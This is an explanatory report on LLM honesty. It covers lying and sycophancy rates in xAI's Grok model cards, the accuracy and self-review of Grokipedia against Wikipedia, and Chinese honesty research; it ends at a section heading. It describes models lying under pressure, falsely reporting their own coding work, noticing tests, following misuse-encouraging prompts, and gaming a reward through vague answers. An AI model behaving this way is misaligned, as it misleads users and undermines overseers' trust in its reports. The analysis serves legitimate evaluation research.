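xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The first card, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), came about six weeks later and gave the model's dishonesty rate.

xAI's model cards show no progress on honesty during 2025. Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4 and scored 49%, one point under the 50% limit. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points in either direction, so the result does not show that the model's true rate was below 50%.

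### How xAI tries to make Grok honest

The cards describe three methods. The simplest is a system prompt instruction to be honest, which was the main safeguard for Grok 4. xAI says this "sharply" reduced deception and that Grok's reasoning sometimes mentioned acting honestly, but it does not report how often the model lied without the instruction.

For Grok 4 Fast, xAI reports that adding a few sentences to the prompt cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, but only from 63% to 54% without it. The model may need to reason about the added instructions before it can apply them, as xAI found with its instructions on refusing harmful requests. One of the added sentences is "If asked to present incorrect information, briefly remind the user of the truth." This closely matches the situation in many MASK questions, so the same instruction might help less when the pressure to lie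 is subtler.

Despite this result, xAI released Grok 4 Fast without the instruction. The card contradicts itself on this point, since one passage says that xAI used the instruction in Grok 4 Fast and another says that the released prompt does not contain it. xAI recommended that developers add the instruction themselves if their applications depended on truthfulness, but users of those applications would not know whether the developers had done so.

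xAI also trained Grok 4.1 to be honest. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says this lowered the rate at which the model lies, although its table shows Grok 4.1 lying more often than Grok 4. Both can be true if Grok 4.1 lied even more before the honesty training, but xAI does not give that figure. The card makes the same claim about sycophancy, although the rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without.

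The third method, which xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes briefly, changes the rewards used in training. Another language model reads Grok's attempt at an exercise and judges how serious any deception was, and xAI lowers Grok's reward accordingly. For example, Grok might lose reward for reporting that its repair to a program works when it never ran the program. xAI applies the penalty both in exercises designed to tempt the model into bad behaviour and in several kinds of ordinary exercise.

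This method depends on how well the judge model detects lies. The judge can catch a false report about a program if it sees what Grok did, but it cannot easily tell whether a false statement about history is a lie or a mistake, because that depends on what Grok believes. Penalising only the lies that the judge detects could also teach Grok to tell lies that are harder to detect. xAI does not name the judge, give the size of the penalty, or compare Grok 4.20 with a version trained without it.

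xAI suggests another cause for the lower rate, that Grok 4.20 is better at following instructions. The same card shows the drawback of relying on this. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of xAI's test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. A model that follows an instruction to be honest more reliably may also follow a dishonest operator's instructions more reliably.

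### Why the rate fell below 1%

Between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, the reported rate of lying fell from 27% to 0.67% in three months. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) uses a new test, MASK-Rectified, whose dataset is "derived from MASK". The new scoring does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly role-playing instead of stating what it believes.

There is a good case for this change. Since August 2025, xAI's cards have defined a lie as a false statement that a model makes knowingly and intends others to believe. The original MASK does not test whether the model intends to be believed, so it counted Gemini's secret-agent fiction as a lie. Excluding such answers brings the test closer to xAI's definition.

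But the exception could also excuse answers that mislead real people. A chatbot that plays the asbestos salesman may treat its answers as role-play, but its customer does not know that they are. A better rule would depend on whether the reader could tell that the answer was fiction. xAI does not explain who or what decides that role-play is obvious, or how it would score this case.

The fall to 0.67% therefore combines a new test with a new model. xAI has published two of the four results needed to separate their effects:

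| Model | Modified MASK | MASK-Rectified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Not published |
| Grok 4.5 | Not published | 0.67% |

Either missing figure would help show how much of the fall came from the new test and how much from the new model. If Grok 4.20 scored 2% on MASK-Rectified, almost all of the fall would come from the new test, while a score of 20% would mean that most came from the new model. xAI could also publish the number of answers it excluded as role-play, with a sample that outsiders could read.

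The earlier fall from 43% to 27% has a similar problem. xAI says it used a modified version of MASK for Grok 4.20 but does not describe the modification. It gives Grok 4's rate as 43%, the same as on the original test. Either the modification made no difference to Grok 4's rate, or xAI copied the old figure without running Grok 4 on the modified test.

Only Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 can be compared directly, because xAI used MASK-Rectified for both. The rate of lying nearly tripled, from 0.67% to 1.90%, though both rates are low. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists the MASK result among several that xAI corrected five days after publication, but does not give the original figure.

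A low score can also mean that a model recognised the test. In its December framework, xAI warned that models may behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. In 9% of the simulated scenarios xAI used to audit Grok 4.20, the model mentioned that it might be under test, and xAI noted that it could also notice without mentioning it. The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 do not report how often the models mentioned being tested.

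In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI calls the 0.67% "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". This matches the June framework, but xAI could have set a much stricter limit, such as a dishonesty rate below 5% on MASK-Rectified, and still released both models.

### Flattery, confidence and false reports

The cards also report other measures related to honesty, shown in the next table for the version of each model that reasons before answering. A dash means these cards give no figure.

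| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, after a wrong hint | 7% | 10% | 19% | 4% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Sycophancy, users with opposite beliefs | 36% | – | – | 35% | – | – |
| Calibration error | 0.58 | – | – | 0.19 | – | – |
| Political bias | 0.36 | 0.79 | – | – | 20.4% (different test) | – |
| Hallucination | – | – | – | – | 0.98% | 1.7% |
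| True reports of its own work | – | – | – | – | 84% | – |

**Sycophancy.** In one test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the fourth element in baking soda is nitrogen. Grok now almost never goes along with this, although xAI switched from Anthropic's version of the test to its own with Grok 4.5. Another test asks questions without an agreed answer twice, as users with opposing views. For example, a user who believes in aliens and one who doesn't both ask what Grok thinks of UFO sightings. Grok 4.20 gave substantially different answers to about a third of these pairs, almost the same share as Grok 4, even though it had become better at rejecting users' factual mistakes.

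**Calibration.** xAI measured this with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that most models get wrong. Grok gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. xAI sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right:

calibration error = √( Σ (n / N) × (confidence − accuracy)² )

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose Grok answers 80 questions with 95% confidence and gets 35% right, and answers 20 with 50% confidence and gets 20% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.60 and 0.30, and the error is 0.55, close to Grok 4's score of 0.58. Grok 4.20's error of 0.19 is a large improvement and the strongest evidence in the cards that a Grok model became more candid about its limits. Grok 4.20 may have improved partly by knowing more, because a model that is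 always 95% sure becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right. xAI does not report how accurate either model was on these questions. With several copies of Grok 4.20 working together, the error was 0.26.

xAI tested Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for political bias with pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. A language model scored each pair 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether Grok's tone favoured one side, with 1 the worst score. Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.79, so at least 58% of the pairs must have scored 1. xAI does not comment on this result in the model card, although it introduces the test by saying that it aims to build truth-seeking models.

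Like Meta's measure of political lean, the test does not show whether the answers are accurate. xAI left political bias out of the Grok 4.1 and 4.20 cards, even though it promoted Grok 4.20 with screenshots of its answers to political questions. The 20.4% for Grok 4.5 is not comparable with the earlier scores because it comes from a test that also penalises Grok for giving opinions when it should stay neutral.

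xAI measures hallucination with a test it wrote, in which another model checks Grok's answers to factual questions for unsupported claims. Grok 4.5's rate was 0.98%, compared with 1.14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.6's rate was higher than GPT-5.5's. xAI does not say whether the rate is a share of answers or of individual claims.

FalseClaimBench, another internal test, measures whether a programming agent truthfully reports what it did. If Grok reports that it fixed a fault and ran a command, xAI checks the files to see whether it did. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, so about one report in six was not fully true. Opus 4.8 scored 59%, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 38%. This is probably the most useful honesty test for people who use Grok to write software, and it addresses the risk that xAI had dismissed with Grok Code Fast 1. A false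 report can be a mistake rather than a lie if the agent has lost track of what it did.

### What outsiders can check

The Grok 4.6 card omits FalseClaimBench and the test of political bias. xAI gives no reason, although it says the model works with more autonomy than Grok 4.5, which makes truthful reports more important. Grok 4.6 did slightly worse than Grok 4.5 on the three measures of honesty and accuracy that appear in both cards (dishonesty, sycophancy and hallucination). Neither card includes the calibration test or the test with opposing users.

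Small errors and unexplained changes also make the cards harder to rely on. The original version of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 65% on FalseClaimBench, but xAI removed that score from the chart without explanation when it revised the card six days later. The revised card also gives two models the same scores on a web research test as on an unrelated database prediction test. This looks like a copying mistake, because the Grok 4.6 card goes back to the original research scores. xAI does sometimes admit errors. It disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that its earlier refusal tests had used only English prompts when they were meant to cover several languages.

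The latest figures also did not come from the Grok that most people talk to. When xAI published the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, it offered the models to programmers and office workers but had not yet added them to its consumer apps or to X. Grok 4.20, which scored 27% on modified MASK, was already in the consumer apps when its card appeared.

Outsiders can run the original MASK on any Grok model that xAI sells access to, but they cannot repeat xAI's own tests, which it has not released. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt Meta's training methods, but outsiders cannot do the same with xAI's, because its model cards describe them in a few sentences each. In its 2025 and early 2026 cards, xAI relied mostly on other organisations' research, including for its main tests of honesty and sycophancy. The only xAI work in the reference lists for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 is the company's safety framework.

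xAI has since moved on to another model. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists Grok 4.7 and describes it as a model that checks its own work, but a card with its honesty scores does not appear to be public yet.

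## Is Grokipedia more truthful than Wikipedia?

xAI also uses Grok to write an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which Musk launched as a more truthful rival to Wikipedia. The evidence so far favours Wikipedia. Grokipedia relies more on weak sources, gives readers less power to correct it, and has made serious mistakes in articles that their subjects checked. However, the large studies comparing the two encyclopedias measure similarity, sources or political slant, and none of them counts how many statements in each are true.

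### Why Musk wanted a rival

In September 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Wikipedia was "hopelessly biased" and that left-wing activists resisted reasonable corrections to its biographies. Musk announced Grokipedia in reply, according to Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025). At its launch on 27 October, he said its goal was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", as Castanet's *Elon Musk launches Grokipedia to compete with online encyclopedia Wikipedia* reported.

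Version 0.1 of Grokipedia had 885,279 articles. Version 0.2 followed in November 2025 and version 0.3 in September 2026. By then Grokipedia had about 6 million articles, all in English. Wikipedia has more than 7 million in English and tens of millions in other languages.

### How Grok writes and corrects articles

According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Musk said that programmers told Grok to "cycle through the million most popular articles in Wikipedia and add, modify, and delete". Wikipedia's licence allows this if the copy credits Wikipedia and keeps the same licence. At launch, 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice crediting Wikipedia and stating the licence, along with a log of Grok's changes. Some of the articles without a notice also contained Wikipedia's text word for word. One article on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's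 mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

xAI publishes the prompts for Grok's replies on X, but Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, found no public rules for how Grokipedia reviews corrections. Readers cannot edit an article themselves. A logged-in reader can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. In the first months it typically decided within about three minutes.

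Grok also suggests changes to its own articles. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits and attributed 57.8% to Grokipedia's automated accounts. In those cases, Grok wrote the article, proposed the change and reviewed it. Articles are also labelled "fact-checked by Grok", but, as with Chain-of-Verification, this checking cannot catch an error that the model repeats when it checks.

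DiResta and Robertson found that the whole system had stopped around 24 April 2026 without an announcement. Readers' requests for Grok to add SpaceX's June stock market flotation to the company's article were still pending in August. After xAI rewrote many articles in March, the log also became unreliable and listed some accepted corrections as rejected, although the articles appeared to include them. Updates resumed in late September.

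### How Wikipedia settles disputes

Wikipedia's published rules require volunteers to be able to attribute information to a reliable published source and forbid them to add their own unpublished analysis. A public history records every change, and editors argue about disputed wording on a page anyone can read. They also maintain a list of sources whose reliability they have often debated.

Wikipedia's rules do not guarantee that an article is true or balanced, since a group of editors can agree on a slanted version. But a reader who suspects this can see who wrote a sentence, read the objections and join the argument. On Grokipedia, a reader can only submit another suggestion to Grok.

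### What the comparisons measured

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, within three days of the launch. They split each article into short passages and used a language model to score how similar the passages were in meaning to Wikipedia's, where 1 is identical. Articles with the Wikipedia licence averaged 0.90 and the others 0.77. The articles Grok had rewritten most included many on politics, history and religion, and many with Wikipedia's highest quality ratings.

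Similarity does not show which version is right. Changing "acquitted" to "convicted" might barely lower the score but would reverse the meaning.

Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared sources, using ratings by Wikipedia's editors and a separate set of scores that combines expert ratings of news sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
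| Citations they rate "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sites with a high outside score | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles citing at least one site that Wikipedia blacklists | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia licence | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's own list favours Wikipedia, because its editors try to follow that list. The outside scores give a similar result, which makes the finding more convincing, but neither set of ratings covers most of the citations. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial arm of Wikipedia's parent foundation, though he did this study independently.

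The worst sources make up a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Citing such sites can be legitimate when an article describes what extremists say, but Grokipedia's article "Clinton body count" used InfoWars as a source on suspicious deaths without warning readers about the site's record.

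*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared the Grokipedia and Wikipedia versions of 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles. Grokipedia's articles were longer, averaging 7,662 words to Wikipedia's 6,280, but they had 20.8 references per thousand words, compared with 35.0 in Wikipedia's.

Researchers measured political slant by giving each news outlet a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and averaging the scores of the outlets an article cited. An article that cites an outlet at −0.4 three times and one at 0.4 once scores −0.2. In the Grokipedia articles that differed most from Wikipedia's, the sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's, mainly on politics, history and religion. The peer-reviewed 2026 version found the shift in religion, history, and literature and art, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on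 more right-leaning news sources, new study*.

This shows a difference between the encyclopedias, but not which is closer to neutral. If Wikipedia's sources lean left, a move to the right could make an article more balanced. An article can also cite a conservative newspaper for an accurate report. Yasseri and Mohammadi say their comparison does not assess factual accuracy.

The newest of these comparisons, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised October 2026), uses articles collected in September 2026. It sorted almost 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles by type of source. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to material written by ordinary internet users, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. The gap in academic sources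 was smaller in science and technology (35% for Wikipedia, 25% for Grokipedia) than in history and society (36% and 14%).

Triedman and Mantzarlis had seemed to find the opposite, with 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. One likely reason for the difference is that they classified websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations in the newer study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and most of these counted as academic.

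A language model sorted the sources, and its labels matched a second model's on 81.8% of a test sample, so small differences between categories mean little. The type of source also doesn't show whether a claim is true, since a journal article can be wrong and a blog post can be right.

### One contested article in both versions

Triedman and Mantzarlis compare the openings of Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on "Media bias in the United States". Wikipedia gives a history, from partisan newspapers in the 18th and 19th centuries to a profession with ethical standards, and then to an internet on which anyone could publish "with little effort or expertise". Grokipedia defines media bias as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant in the news coverage of major mainstream outlets". It attributes the slant to an ideological imbalance among journalists and describes the result as unfavourable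 coverage of conservatives.

Researchers can check some of this by surveying journalists about their politics and studying news coverage for slant. But finding that many journalists hold left-wing views would not prove that their coverage is slanted, since they may keep their politics out of their reports. Grokipedia's opening presents the link as established.

Grokipedia's definition of media bias is the larger problem. If media bias in America means a liberal slant in mainstream outlets, a conservative channel that distorts the news falls outside the subject. Every fact in such an article could be accurate and the reader would still get a partial picture. Wikipedia's opening has its own slant, because it presents professional journalism as responsible and amateurs as the threat, which Triedman and Mantzarlis call perhaps overly critical of the internet. But it allows for media bias in either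 political direction.

### Mistakes in Grokipedia's biographies

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, has two Grokipedia articles. One credits him with the baseball career of another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. The other is about the right man, but Adair found 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Seven seemed to be entirely made up, such as an award he never won. His Wikipedia article has 700 words and no errors.

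Other people have reported similar problems. The video creator Nuseir Yassin judged his 10,000-word article 95% accurate, but it said he was divorced, though he has never married (IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?*). If an article that long makes 500 claims, 95% accuracy means 25 of them are false. DiResta reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that her entry falsely said her research team had censored 22 million tweets.

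These cases show that Grokipedia's mistakes can be serious and that Grok's own fact-check did not catch them. The cases can't be used to estimate the site's error rate, because people with a bad entry have more reason to write about it, and biographies of living people may be harder for Grok than articles on chemistry.

### The case for Grokipedia

Supporters have a point about bias at Wikipedia. Yasseri and Mohammadi cite research that found uneven coverage of topics and an early political slant that weakened over time. Adair thinks his Wikipedia entry, though accurate, dwells on trivial events and omits criticism of his work, and he credits Grok with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who now criticizes it, found correct information in his Grokipedia entry that Wikipedia lacked, but the entry also contained made-up claims.

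No group of volunteers could write 5 million articles in a few months, but Grokipedia's scale is an advantage only if readers can rely on the added text. The length of its articles also helps less than it seems to, because some of the text is repetition. Adair's article, for example, explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times.

Speed was the strongest argument for Grokipedia while the system worked. Before the freeze, Grok approved about three-quarters of factual suggestions, often within minutes, while a Wikipedia editor may take days to respond. But quick approval is only useful if Grok can tell good corrections from bad ones, and nobody outside xAI has measured that. The five months without updates also showed that a centrally run encyclopedia can stop updating all its articles at once.

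Competition from Grokipedia may have helped Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies in which those with a Grokipedia counterpart later gained more readers and more human edits.

### How model-written text becomes a source for models

Other companies' chatbots also cite Grokipedia. In a count published in March 2026 and reported by DiResta and Robertson, the marketing company Ahrefs found roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. The Verge reported that Google's and Microsoft's assistants used Grokipedia mainly for obscure questions, where few other sources could expose a mistake.

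Grokipedia cites some of Grok's answers to users as sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that people had shared on X, including one in the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium.

1. A user asks Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok gives a long answer and describes some of it as speculative.
2. The user shares the conversation on X.
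3. Grok cites the conversation in Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, without the warning.
4. Another chatbot finds the article and cites it to someone else.
5. People repeat the claim on other websites, which models later search or learn from.

Triedman and Mantzarlis documented the first three steps in this case, and the Ahrefs count shows that the fourth happens with Grokipedia articles in general. It is reasonable to expect the fifth, but nobody has traced a particular false claim through the whole chain. The danger is that one guess by Grok would look like several independent sources. A chatbot that searches the web to check the claim would find copies of it and could become more confident that it is true.

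Grokipedia can also pick up errors from Wikipedia. Grok copied a lot from Wikipedia, but Grokipedia's launch articles cited it and its sister sites only 445 times, so a reader who finds the same mistake in both encyclopedias may think that one confirms the other. Wikipedia's editors have ruled out Grokipedia as a source in almost all cases to try to keep its errors out of Wikipedia.

### What a fair accuracy test would need

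Researchers would need to choose articles at random, with a second sample weighted towards the most-read articles. Wikipedia's most-edited pages alone would be a poor sample, because its volunteers have worked hardest on them. The Grokipedia and Wikipedia versions of each article should also date from the same day.

Researchers could split each article into single claims, as FActScore does with biographies. FActScore usually checks claims against Wikipedia, which would make Wikipedia right by definition, so the checkers would need other sources. Both encyclopedias and any copies of them should be removed from the search results. The checkers should also see each claim without knowing which encyclopedia it came from.

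The score would have to include both the share of claims that are true and the number of important facts covered, since Wikipedia's short biography of Adair avoided errors partly by saying less. Repeated claims should count once, and an invented divorce should lower the score more than a date that is wrong by a day. Each cited source should be checked separately to see whether it supports the claim. PolitiFact found a Grokipedia article that said a singer's father died in 2021 but cited a 2017 report.

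On contested subjects, people with different political views would need to judge what each version leaves out, because checking individual claims would miss the problem with Grokipedia's definition of media bias. Both encyclopedias are public, so outsiders could do all of these checks without xAI's help.

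## What have Chinese companies and universities published on honesty?

Chinese universities have published regularly on honesty since 2023, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has tested how often models lie. The companies have written less. DeepSeek and Moonshot published long lists of test results with their 2026 flagship models, but they presented factual accuracy as a measure of knowledge and included no section on honesty. Chinese honesty research is often said to be sparse, which is largely true of these two companies but not of the universities.

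### A definition taken from Confucius

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, December 2023) calls a model honest if it answers the questions it knows the answers to and declines the rest. The group, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University, based this definition on a saying of Confucius, that wisdom means saying you know when you know and that you don't when you don't.

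This is closer to what other researchers call abstention. A model fails the test if it invents a chemist's birthday instead of saying "I don't know", but the study doesn't cover a model that knows asbestos is dangerous and tells a customer otherwise. The group left out lying because it reasoned that models generally don't give wrong information when they know the right answer, unless a prompt, further training or a special situation pushes them to. The MASK benchmark later showed that little pressure is needed to make models lie.

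### How the training works

Yang and colleagues worked mainly with the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat and used 8,000 trivia questions as training data.

1. **Sample.** The model answers each question ten times.
2. **Sort.** If at least one answer in ten is right, the question counts as known. Otherwise it counts as unknown.
3. **Write the examples.** For a known question, the example is one of the model's own correct answers. For an unknown one, it is an apology and a refusal.
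4. **Train.** The model learns to imitate these examples.

The cut-off in step 2 is crude, because a model that gets a question right once in ten tries has probably guessed. Two other versions use more of the information in the ten answers. One trains the model to state its confidence first, for example that it is "about 90% confident". The other turns all ten answers into training examples, replacing each wrong one with a refusal, so the training data reflects how reliable the model is on each question. Meta's knowledge probing for Llama 3, published the next year, follows a similar principle.

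### Scoring caution without rewarding silence

A model that declines every question never makes anything up, so the researchers needed a score that also penalised needless refusals. They compare the same model before and after training.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before training, gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and never declines. After training it does this:

| Before training | Right after | Wrong after | Declines after |
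|---|---|---|---|
| Right (60) | 50 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong (40) | 5 | 14 | 21 |

The *prudence score* covers questions that the model could not answer before and still cannot. Five of the 40 drop out because the model now gets them right. It declines 21 of the other 35:

prudence = 21 / 35 = 60%

The *over-conservativeness score* covers the 60 questions that the model could answer before. It now declines six of them:

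over-conservativeness = 6 / 60 = 10%

The honesty score is the average of prudence and the complement of over-conservativeness:

honesty = (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%

A model scores 50% if it always declines to answer or never does, so 50% is the baseline. The four questions that went from right to wrong lower accuracy, which the group reports separately, but don't affect the honesty score.

The next table gives the main results as percentages. The last column comes from 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have known about.

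| Version of Llama 2 13B Chat | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy | Declined unknowable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 | 0 |
| Trained to answer everything | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 | 0 |
| Prompt that permits refusal | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple sorting | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 | 34.2 |
| Confidence stated in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 | 79.9 |
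| All ten answers used | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 86.2 |

Giving the model permission to refuse improved honesty much less than training did. Training on all ten answers gave the highest honesty score, but the model lost almost five points of accuracy, and on another set of general questions it declined 24% of those it had previously got right. Training the model to state its confidence in words improved honesty nearly as much, with almost no loss of accuracy. GPT-4 rated the general helpfulness of the model trained on all ten answers at 8.56 out of 10, down from 8.62 before training.

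The version trained to answer everything learned from examples that gave the correct answer, instead of a refusal, to questions the model did not know. Its accuracy then fell to 87.7% on 1,000 questions that the original model always got right. This agrees with what Lin and colleagues found while developing FLAME at Meta, that teaching a model unfamiliar facts also teaches it to make facts up.

The method's weakness is that it treats a right answer as proof of knowledge and a wrong one as proof of ignorance. A model that has absorbed a popular myth will repeat it sincerely, but under this definition it should have declined to answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that a wrong answer to a trivia question is more likely to be made up than believed. That is reasonable for trivia but would not hold for questions about common misconceptions.

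### Other university work

Researchers at Renmin University of China and the University of Montreal released HaluEval, a hallucination test, in 2023 and estimated that ChatGPT made up unverifiable information in about 19.5% of its answers to general requests. HalluQA, a test from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has 450 questions in Chinese designed to provoke hallucination, many about Chinese history and customs. Eighteen of the 24 models tested hallucinated on more than half the questions.

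R-Tuning, a method led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, resembles the confidence version of Yang's training. The model learns to say after each answer whether it is sure or unsure, depending on whether it got that training question right. BeHonest, a 2024 benchmark from the Shanghai Jiao Tong group, tests whether a model avoids deceiving people, which *Alignment for Honesty* had left out, as well as whether it knows its limits and answers consistently. *HonestLLM* (2024) extended the idea from missing facts to missing abilities, with a dataset of six kinds of request that a language model cannot fulfil.

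By 2026 the work had moved to reinforcement learning, where models can learn to exploit the scoring. *KARL* (2026) rewarded a model for answering within the limits of its knowledge and used another model to label each answer correct, incorrect or an abstention. The trained model learned to be vague. Asked for the chemist's birthday, such a model might reply that it was possibly 4 April, though this is uncertain. If 4 April is right, the judge counts the answer as correct, and if it is wrong, the judge counts it as an abstention, so the model avoids the penalty for a wrong answer. To prevent this, *KARL* first searches each answer for phrases such as "I don't know" and counts any answer that contains one as an abstention. The judge model then only decides whether the remaining answers are right or wrong.

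Researchers at Peking University have concentrated on deception. They led *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of how deceptive behaviour arises in a model and how developers can detect and reduce it. Ji and colleagues, also from Peking University, built DeceptionBench. Like MASK, this test compares a model's belief with its answer under pressure, but it counts the answer as deceptive only if the model's written reasoning agrees with the belief and the final answer contradicts it. In the asbestos example, the model would write in its reasoning that asbestos causes cancer and then tell the customer that it is safe. This is stronger evidence than MASK's, which is only a contradiction between two separate conversations, but the test cannot detect deception when the model doesn't write the true answer in its reasoning.

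In 2025 another group, Huang and colleagues, published a different benchmark also called DeceptionBench. A DeceptionBench figure, such as Meta's 1.6% for Muse Spark, is comparable only with results from the same test.

### Alibaba's test of short facts

The best-known company work is about factuality. He, Li and colleagues (2024), of Alibaba's shopping division, Taobao & Tmall Group, built *Chinese SimpleQA*, which they describe as the first comprehensive Chinese test of short factual answers. It follows the format of OpenAI's English SimpleQA and covers six main topics and 99 subtopics. The answers are short, so grading is easy to automate, and they do not change over time, so the test does not need updating each year. This rules out questions such as who the current mayor of Shanghai is.

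Tests in this family can measure a model's honesty about its limits separately from its knowledge, if their makers report both. *ChineseEcomQA* (2025) has 1,800 questions about concepts in online shopping. Three models vote to grade each answer as correct, wrong or not attempted. But the headline figure is only the share of correct answers, so declining to answer scores the same as answering wrongly. Kalai and colleagues criticised other benchmarks for the same incentive to guess.

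Researchers at Tencent and several universities published a widely cited survey of hallucination in 2023. It distinguishes statements that conflict with the user's request, with what the model wrote earlier, and with known facts. All three count as errors regardless of what the model believes.

### DeepSeek's reports

DeepSeek made its clearest claim in May 2025, when it updated its R1 reasoning model to R1-0528. In its Chinese-language announcement, the company said the new version hallucinated about 45% to 50% less than the old one when rewriting, summarising and answering questions about a text. The user supplies the text in these tasks, so the claim covers only what Meta's HalluLens calls intrinsic hallucination, not errors in facts the model recalls from memory. DeepSeek did not name a public test that outsiders could use to check the figure.

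*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its next generation of models, covers factual accuracy under "Knowledge". DeepSeek reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, significantly outperforms other leading open models on SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA but trails Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests. The smaller V4-Flash does worse, which DeepSeek attributes to its size: 284 billion parameters compared with 1.6 trillion. Size explains how many facts a model can store, but not whether it guesses when it has not stored the fact, which the same tests could also measure.

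The report's table of contents has sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and programming, but none on safety or honesty. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction-following, then trained one model to imitate them all. It does not include honesty in its examples of these fields.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot publishes under the name of its product, Kimi. In the July launch post for its K3 model, Kimi (2026) gave 35 rows of results for programming, agent work, reasoning and vision, none of which measures hallucination or honesty. One vision test, WorldVQA ForceAnswer, seems from its name to require an answer every time, which would prevent the model from abstaining.

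The post does list limitations. K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and its output quality can become unstable if the user switches to it from another model mid-session. Kimi also admits that K3 is noticeably less pleasant to use than its strongest American rivals. The list does not mention false statements.

An outside test filled part of the gap. The Decoder reported K3's results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis. K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for the previous model, while its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. The Decoder concluded that K3 makes up more answers even as it gets more right. That is true but easy to misread, because the hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did *not* get right. Converted to shares of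 all questions, the results look like this:

| Out of 100 questions | Previous model | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 46 |
| Wrong | about 26 | about 28 |
| Declined or only partly right | about 41 | about 26 |

K3 declined far fewer questions and answered most of the extra ones correctly, giving only about two more wrong answers per hundred questions. Whether that made it less honest depends on how confident it sounded when it was wrong, which these figures do not measure.

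### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for lying

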